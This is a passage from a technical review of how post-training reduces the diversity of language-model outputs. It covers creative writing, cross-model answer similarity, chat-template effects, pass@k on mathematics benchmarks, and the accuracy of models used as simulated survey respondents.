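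Both findings can be true because the judge evaluated individual stories, so it could not penalise a model for writing much the same story 16 times. Post-training helps someone who wants one good story, but it may not help someone who wants 16 different plots to choose from. The win rate is also limited evidence of quality, since a small base model is poor at following a writing prompt.

Other measures might detect narrowing that sentence vectors miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became less varied in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

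### Other sizes and families

The stage-by-stage figures come from one model family at one size, and the two main branches aren't independent, because Instruct started from Think. Their similar end points of 34% and 38% are therefore weak evidence that post-training has a natural floor. The low temperature is a smaller concern, because the base model's semantic diversity was 0.37 at the recommended settings instead of 0.32, a small difference compared with the 62% loss after Think's SFT. But that check didn't cover the post-trained models, so the gap between them and the base model could be larger or smaller at a temperature of 1.

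Model size may matter more. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that SFT narrows the output of larger models more. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, examined four 32-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoints, one from each stage from the base model to RLVR. They gave each model the opening of a published story and drew five continuations. Variation in style among the five fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO, and RLVR changed it little. DPO therefore caused most of the loss at this size and on this task. The effect of SFT is uncertain because the base model received only the story's opening, while the later models also received an instruction in a chat format.

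They also compared the models with human writers, which the 7-billion-parameter study did not. Across continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human writers' style. After SFT it varied 0.84 times as much as theirs, and after RLVR about half as much. Some narrowing therefore brought variation closer to the human level, so a base model's spread is not always the right target. However, the style itself moved further from that of the human writers at SFT and again at DPO. Emotional content also went from above the human level to below it on one measure. A classifier labelled about 47% of the base model's sentences as expressing conflict, compared with 20% of the human sentences and 7.5% of the sentences after RLVR.

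Compared with their base versions, instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models showed the same drop in emotional intensity, and their stories also moved between topics more evenly. Their style narrowed less consistently. These comparisons had no intermediate checkpoints, so they support the overall trend but don't show how much each training stage contributed to it.

### Similar answers from different companies

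Models can also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real conversations with chatbots. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked to describe a line of slim phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

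A shared training objective might push separate models towards the same answers, but shared data could have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may draw on common sources of data, or that text written by one company's model may end up in another's training set. They could not test either explanation, because the companies don't disclose enough about their training. The second explanation resembles how Think was trained, since all its SFT examples came from two other models. If many developers train on the outputs of the same few models, their own models could lose diversity separately and still converge on the same answers.

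Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. But any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the median similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues emphasise. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither team collected human answers, so it's hard to say whether the models agree more than people would.

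The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. In the original paper's data, the shares were 90.2% for the river and 3.3% for weaving. The answers do concentrate on one image, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

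Their objection applies less to the Olmo 3 results. The base and post-trained models answered the same prompts, so a shared subject raises the similarity scores of both.

### The effect of the chat template

Chat software surrounds each request with a template, which uses markers to show who is speaking and where the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether these markers affect diversity. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template, leaving the weights unchanged. When they asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the requests with the template produced mostly science stories, while those without it also produced stories about sport, health and politics. Across the five models and nine tasks, requests without the template produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons.

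Raising the temperature increased diversity for both templated and bare requests, but less for the templated ones. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones restored only a little diversity, and even using the plain words "user" and "assistant" produced less diverse answers than a bare request.

Removing the template lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 39% to 24% in a version of Llama 3.2 3B that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned. Part of the drop occurred because the model had been trained with the template. When they fine-tuned the same base model on requests without a template, it got 44% right and gave more varied answers than the templated model on eight of the nine tasks.

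This result qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the narrowing lies in the weights and that changes at the time of use can't fix it. Their test used an empty reasoning block, which presumably leaves the rest of the chat template in place, so it could not detect the template's effect. During ordinary fine-tuning, the template always appears alongside curated answers, so a model can learn to narrow its output when the template is present. In that case, the narrowing is in the weights but depends partly on the prompt. Similarly, GPT-3's instruction-tuned successor gave more evenly spread random numbers when janus's prompt imitated a Python session.

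## Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

If a program can check answers, a model can attempt the same problem many times and needs only one success. Losing variety then has a direct cost, because repeating a wrong answer never helps. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

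A model's score on a benchmark is the average over the problems.

Suppose a broad model solves each problem with probability 0.1 per attempt, while a narrow model solves half the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 | 47% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c right answers, and work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains at least one of them:

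estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%. This shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average, while the estimator is unbiased.

### A lead that reverses

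Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, making 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

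Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't add new ones. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 similar problems and on the easier MATH500.

| Training steps | Similar problems, k = 1 | Similar problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
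| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the similar problems, the first 150 training steps raised the score at k = 1 by 14.9 points and lowered the score at k = 256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised the score at k = 1 by 3.2 points and lowered the score at k = 256 by 4.4. The drop at k = 256 also depended on the algorithm. Models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on these problems, so their statement that base models consistently score higher at large k is too strong.

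Lower entropy explains only part of the loss in pass@k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the score remained below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much worse, similar to how a heavier penalty reduced diversity in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a proof that gains in pass@1 can force losses on some problems. It treats training as moving probability among solution strategies that all problems share. When different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. Suppose, much as in the 70/30 question, that algebra solves 70% of problems and geometry solves the other 30%. A model that uses algebra 70% of the time and geometry 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 58% and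 a pass@10 of 99%. A model that always uses algebra scores 70% at every k. The proof doesn't cover models that learn to recognise which strategy a problem needs, and such models could improve at every k.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A high pass@k can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) reports that a base model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers.

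Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such GSM8K problems it answered correctly, and to five of six from a filtered set of AIME problems. They also found the same reversal on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts.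 Its advantage was less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and it had none on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each solution several times, but its errors could still affect the result.

Rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reason badly and reach it 10% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts score on average 0.64 above this and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so training favours sound reasoning.

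*Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model with an optional thinking mode on 50 hard problems, with 192 attempts at each, and checked the reasoning. Under the strictest check, the model before reinforcement learning solved 10% of the problems without thinking mode and 50% with it. After reinforcement learning, it solved 52% without thinking mode and 60% with it. Most of the gain without thinking mode therefore matched what the model could already do with thinking mode on. The rise from 50% to 60% is only five problems, and another trained version solved 46%.

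### Which crossings are real

Yang (2026) argues in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that many published crossings could be noise. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so a separate error bar at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang tested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, on 1,000 problems. Only one model showed a statistically supported crossing, and it was no longer supported after Yang corrected for multiple tests.

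Limits on answer length also affect the result, because answers cut off at the limit count as wrong. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unsupported crossing at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the starting model's answers but only 12% of DeepScaleR's.

Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR fell behind its starting model somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts. ProRL, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell behind its own starting model somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts, even though its developers had trained it for unusually long to extend what it could solve. The results did not establish that either of two 7-billion-parameter models fell behind within 128 attempts. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter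 base model with GRPO in four ways. All four versions fell behind the base model near 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained by SFT stayed ahead throughout.

The loss came from a small minority of problems. On average, RLVR improved the models' chances on hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. For example, ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Such changes matter more at large k. A problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training cuts the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success falls to 2.5%.

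Training a model on one problem can reduce the variety of its answers to another. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many different final answers models gave during training and how many the starting model gave in the same number of attempts. The models in training gave fewer different answers, even to questions they had never solved. Those questions produced no reward, so the loss of variety must have spread from the questions the models were solving.

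### Learning to solve new problems

Some of the newest results support the view that RLVR mostly strengthens existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong with greedy decoding and a trained version got right. The base model solved each of them within 64 sampled attempts. In a small experiment in *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but its pass@64 was higher before training.

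Coverage doesn't always shrink. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through RLVR on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, and the curves didn't cross. They still interpret this as sharpening, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems.

Strengthening an ability is also harder to distinguish from creating one when a solution has many steps. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), RLVR builds new abilities by making simpler steps reliable enough to combine. If each step of a ten-step solution succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time.

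As the film-quotation task showed, learning something new depends on rare successes during training. If the chance of success is 0.1% and each GRPO group contains eight attempts, only about one group in 125 contains a success. In the toy world of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the model kept its old habit unless the expected number of groups with a success exceeded a threshold, in which case it learned the new action and applied it widely.

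The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model partway through pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. The paper suggests that the model had already seen solutions during SFT, which left less for it to discover through reinforcement learning.

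Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply the missing successes. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

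This is good evidence that a training process can extend what a model solves, but this process also used the teacher's solutions, so the gain didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. The starting scores are also oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problems at k = 1. If a tight limit on answer length caused this, some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

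### Training for many attempts

Song and colleagues tried two ways to keep a model's answers varied during training. One gives a bonus for answers the model has rarely produced. In one version the bonus is 1/√N − 0.5, where N is the number of times the answer has appeared, so it is positive for the first three appearances and negative after the fourth. The other penalises an answer for matching others in the same group. Both need answers a program can compare, and they suit mathematics because the starting models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

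The penalty for repetition preserved more variety than plain GRPO at the end of training. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it raised final pass@32 from 39.5% to 42.6% and pass@1 from 21.5% to 23.8%. With the Qwen2.5 7B base model, pass@32 rose from 59.3% to 61.0% and pass@1 barely changed. But Llama had reached a pass@32 of 46.5% at its best checkpoint under plain GRPO, so stopping earlier would have preserved more variety than the penalty did.

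Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, instead changed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They applied it only to training questions that the starting model nearly always solved, to keep the trained model close to the starting model's own correct solutions. The model could change freely on harder questions. For the penalty, they tried forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, including scores for a Llama model trained only to write database queries.

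| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on database queries | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.1 | 60.4 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 51.8 | 52.4 | 67.7 |
| Reverse KL | 49.6 | 48.5 | 68.0 |
| Forward KL on mastered questions | 54.4 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| JS on mastered questions | 54.2 | 60.2 | 70.7 |

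The starting scores for Llama differ because the middle column leaves out AIME 2025. The new penalties prevented most of Llama's losses and added to Qwen's gains. They also preserved mathematical skill when the training was on something else. These results don't settle the dispute over forward and reverse KL, because the method also rehearses stored correct solutions, which could explain much of the benefit.

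On the database queries themselves, there was still a trade-off between variety and accuracy. GRPO raised Llama's accuracy with greedy decoding from 42.4% to 58.5% but lowered its pass@16 from 75.0% to 67.7%. With the JS penalty, greedy accuracy was 62.8% and pass@16 was 72.4%. When Li and colleagues applied the penalty to all the training questions, pass@16 rose to 76.6%, higher than the starting model's, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%.

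### When the loss matters

A chatbot user gets one answer per question, so pass@1 is the right measure, and RLVR usually improves it. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k in pass@k between 2 and 32 even for comparing reasoning ability, because a model can score well through lucky guesses when k is very large.

Pass@k at large k matters when software can check each answer, as a proof checker or a set of programming tests can. Voting selects the most common answer, so one correct attempt is not enough. If a model is right 10% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, taking more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to beat the right one, even though pass@100 is nearly 100%.

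In research, a single valid proof is enough, so variety among attempts is valuable. But making an existing ability more reliable can also lead to discoveries. If training raises the chance of finding a proof in one attempt from one in a million to one in a thousand, the chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts rises from about 0.1% to 63%. The base model could also find the proof eventually, but that is of little use if it needs more attempts than anyone can run.

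A team with a reliable checker can also split its attempts between the models from before and after training. In the opening example, two attempts by the narrow model solve 49.5% of problems and two by the broad model solve 19%, but one attempt by each solves 50.5%. With 50 attempts each, the two models together solve 99.7%.

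## Simulating survey respondents

Some survey researchers now use language models in place of human respondents. In the usual method, often called silicon sampling, the model answers each question many times, each time as a different person described by traits such as age, sex and party. The researcher then counts the answers as if they came from a poll. According to Verasight (2025), a company that surveys real people, some startups selling simulated respondents had reached high valuations by mid-2025.

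A simulated poll needs the right spread of answers as well as the right average. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, half of a population rates a political party at 20 and the other half at 80. A model that answers 50 every time gets the average right but misses the division. The missing spread also makes statistical tests understate the uncertainty. The margin of error for the average is about 1.9 points with 1,000 real answers from this population, but zero with 1,000 identical answers.

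In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this problem when they had ChatGPT play different people and rate 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters, but its individual ratings varied less than real people's. Regression coefficients, which estimate how ratings change with people's characteristics, often differed significantly from those in the real data.

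In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had already compared whole distributions of answers. They built a question set, OpinionQA, from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and found that models' answers differed substantially from those of US demographic groups. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that the gap remained even when the prompt steered a model towards a particular group. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) report in *Emulate or Estimate?* that base models came closer to the human distributions. This was an early sign that post-training might be part of the problem.

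### Consensus and disagreement in SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, which included opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. For each multiple-choice question, a model predicted how a population's answers would divide among the options. The score compares the prediction's total variation distance (TV) from the human answers with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

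score = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. On the 70/30 question from the start of this report, the uniform guess has a TV of 0.20, so a prediction of 80/20 scores 50 and one of 99/1 scores −45. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average TV for the whole dataset, because dividing by each question's own TV would mean dividing by zero when people split evenly.

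The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, with an average TV of 0.19 compared with 0.35 for the uniform guess. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Letting Claude reason before it answered lowered its score slightly, to 39.5.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly among all the options. Where people mostly agreed, the tuned models scored up to 40 points higher. Their advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, so the 70/30 question, at 0.88, is in the range where tuning hurts.

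The correlation is so strong partly because it uses averages over groups of questions. In a regression on individual questions, the entropy of the human answers, the model, and the dataset together explained only 17% of the variation in TV.

The scoring method also favours flat predictions on divided questions. Because it divides by a dataset average, a uniform guess scores 100 when people split evenly and far below zero when they all agree. The base models made flatter predictions than the tuned models, and many of the base models' overall scores were close to zero. Some of their advantage on divided questions may come from this flatness rather than knowledge of the population.

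*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared answer percentages written by a tuned model, OLMo 3.1 32B, with World Values Survey results from 66 countries and regions. The prompt named no country. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia was spread almost evenly over the options, so a flat prediction matched it well.

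SimBench also includes OLMo 2 models from each stage of post-training:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Scores fell after SFT at all three sizes. DPO then lowered the smallest model's score further, but it reversed most of the fall at 13 billion parameters and raised the score above its level before SFT at 32 billion. DPO therefore doesn't always make a model worse at predicting a population, even if it narrows the range of answers the model gives when sampled.

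### Testing the causal explanation

Hu and colleagues argue that instruction tuning helps simulation by making models better at following the request, but hurts it by lowering the entropy of their predictions. They separated the two effects with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the part that works through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's prediction, and the part that doesn't.

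The analysis uses two regressions, both controlling for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of the human answers. In the first, tuning lowered the normalised entropy of predictions by 0.11. In the second, which held tuning fixed, raising that entropy from 0 to 1 was associated with a score 15.60 points higher. The indirect effect is the product of these two figures, or −1.74 points when calculated before rounding. The direct effect of tuning, with entropy held fixed, was +6.46 points, so the total effect was +4.72 points.

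The causal interpretation has a serious weakness, because Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They took the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. The measurement method always changed along with tuning, so the regressions can't separate their effects. Some of the +6.46 may come from asking for percentages rather than from tuning.

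That benefit can be large. When Hu and colleagues used letter probabilities for tuned models too, every model they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero. Their choice to use each kind of model in the way that suits it is reasonable for finding the best simulator, but much less suitable for explaining why one kind does better.

The indirect effect has the same problem, because the fall of 0.11 comes from comparing the entropy of written percentages with the entropy of letter probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured both in six tuned models on three sets of survey questions. Average normalised entropy was 0.85 for the written percentages and 0.32 for the letter probabilities, compared with 0.75 for people. The −1.74 is therefore weak evidence of how much narrower a tuned model's answers become when it plays one respondent at a time.

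The regression also assumes that extra entropy has the same effect on every question. Hu and colleagues' main result implies otherwise, since a flatter prediction should help where people disagree and hurt where they agree.

### Training on human choices

Centaur allows a cleaner comparison. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in laboratory experiments. Hu and colleagues classed Centaur and its smaller version, Minitaur, as base models, so the method of measurement didn't change.

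| Llama 3.1 version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Trained on human choices (Minitaur or Centaur) | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | −0.2 | 16.6 |

Training on human choices improved the score at both sizes. Like the base models, Minitaur and Centaur did better on questions where people disagreed more. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 70-billion-parameter results, where ordinary instruction tuning raised the score about twice as much as Centaur's training did. At 8 billion parameters, instruction tuning lowered the score, while Minitaur's training on human choices raised it by about 10 points. Post-training on suitable data can therefore improve simulation without the usual narrowing. Fine-tuning for spread builds on this idea.

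### Playing one person or describing everyone

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested base and tuned models on the same two tasks. In "emulation", the model answers as a single participant, and the researcher combines many answers into a distribution. In "estimation", the model writes the percentages for the whole population. GPT-4o is much better at estimation, as Jang and colleagues found with opinion polls, but there was no base version to compare it with.

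The study used three matched pairs of models and 59 four-option questions on economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. The models simulated the US public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, and another model matched the answers to the survey options. The table gives the average TV distance from the real results across the seven populations.

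| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B (tuned version 3.1) | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation for every pair and population, while the tuned models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs. Both kinds of model wrote out percentages for the estimation task, so this result supports the view that tuning helps models describe populations. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates, with an average total variation distance of 0.142.

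The prompts still differed, because for emulation the base models continued an interview transcript, while the tuned models followed an instruction to answer as a participant. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety, but those models' answers were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared two-word phrases.

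The base models were more accurate than the tuned models, but still not accurate. A uniform guess had an average TV of 0.271, and the base models beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They always beat it for Democrats and very liberal people, but never for Republicans or very conservative people. Most of this contrast comes from the uniform guess, which had a TV of about 0.33 for the two left-leaning groups and about 0.24 for the two right-leaning ones. The base models' errors differed less, at 0.24 to 0.28 for the left-leaning groups and 0.27 to 0.30 for the right-leaning ones.

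Sampling error also makes emulation score worse. About 80 of every 100 base-model answers were clear enough to match to an option. With 80 answers, even a perfect simulator would have a TV of about 0.08 if people split evenly among four options. The matching also added error, since the judge model agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of a sample.

The base models did better on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into another. If everyone answers "strongly agree", predicting "agree" and predicting "strongly disagree" both have a TV of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3. On Wasserstein distance, the base models beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. When they put too much probability on the wrong option, that option was usually close to the right one.

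### Exaggerated differences between groups

Grief-Albert and colleagues also compared the TV between the simulated answers of each pair of groups with the TV between their real answers. The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. The base models also reproduced the order of the differences more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models.

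The true shrinkage is probably greater than the measured 70%, because random variation makes groups look more different than they are. Two sets of 80 answers drawn from the same even four-way split would have a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.11 on average.

Stereotyping could produce the doubling, but so could a loss of entropy. Suppose Democrats split 60/40 on a question and Republicans split 40/60, a difference of 0.20. If a model sharpens these splits to 90/10 and 10/90, the difference grows to 0.80. But if the real splits are 70/30 and 60/40, and the model turns both into 99/1, the difference of 0.10 disappears. Sharpening therefore exaggerates differences between groups with opposite majorities and can erase differences between groups that share a majority.

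Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that answers become less varied because post-training steers a model towards a single character, the helpful assistant. A base model continuing an interview with a Republican can draw directly on the many ways Republicans write, whereas a tuned model may write what an assistant would say when playing a Republican. The tuned model would still be good at estimating percentages, because a helpful assistant answers factual questions with what it knows. They acknowledge that post-training might simply lower entropy, without involving any character.

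Lower entropy explains many of the results on its own. GPT-4o's random numbers also cluster on a few values, although generating them doesn't require the model to play anyone. But lower entropy doesn't explain why models represent some views worse than others. In SimBench, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on a test of Machiavellianism and on questions about conspiracy theories. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to behave well may stop them from simulating such views, which fits the assistant account better than the entropy account. This evidence is indirect because it comes from written predictions, not from models playing respondents. A more direct test would check whether a tuned model's internal representations of different groups all depend on its representation of the assistant.

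### How far to trust written percentages

If a tuned model describes populations better than it imitates people, researchers can ask it what percentage of people would choose each answer, though its estimates may not match how the model itself would answer. Liu and colleagues found that for 37% of World Values Survey questions, the top answer in a model's written percentages differed from the answer whose letter the model gave the highest probability. The written percentages weren't clearly better at identifying the most common human answer, so their advantage was mainly in matching the spread of human answers.

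Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions. Across six models and three sets of questions, this raised the share of questions with matching top answers from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the total variation distance to the human results from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture could help predict what a model will do in a simulation, but a researcher estimating public opinion has no reason to accept the extra error.

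Written distributions also depend heavily on which model produces them. Huang and colleagues gave nine open models descriptions of travellers and asked for the probability of choosing each of 300 US airports as a destination. Each model's leading destinations changed little when they repeated a request, but the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the traveller descriptions. A model's consistent answers are therefore not necessarily reliable, though the study had no human data to show which model was closer to real travellers.

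Agreement between models isn't good evidence of accuracy either. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to predict survey results. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 percentage points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

Bang and colleagues measure a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give the same average squared error. The best model matched 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and 49 on 250 questions from polls taken after all the models had been trained. On a 60/40 question, a sample of 23 people typically misses by about 10 percentage points and a sample of 49 by about 7. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model matched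 only 13 to 17 respondents.

Collecting more predictions didn't help much. On the older surveys, all 16 models combined predicted results only about as well as a sample of 25 respondents would, because the models made many of the same mistakes. Having a model play a panel of 16 people was no more reliable than asking it for the percentages directly.

Real answers improved the predictions much more. In weekly US polls, the best model's predictions for a demographic or political group were as accurate as polling 27 of its members. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, they were as accurate as polling 163. The model was better at estimating how a group differed from the whole population than at estimating the result for either one.

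### When minority answers disappear

A simulation can score well even if it leaves out a minority completely. Suppose a city wants to accept benefit applications only online, and 92% of residents could apply that way but 8% could not. If every simulated resident answers "yes", the TV is only 0.08, and the SimBench score is 81 with the uniform guess for that question as the baseline. But the 8% are the people the city most needs to know about. The tuned models may therefore have lost minority answers even though they made large gains on questions where people mostly agree.

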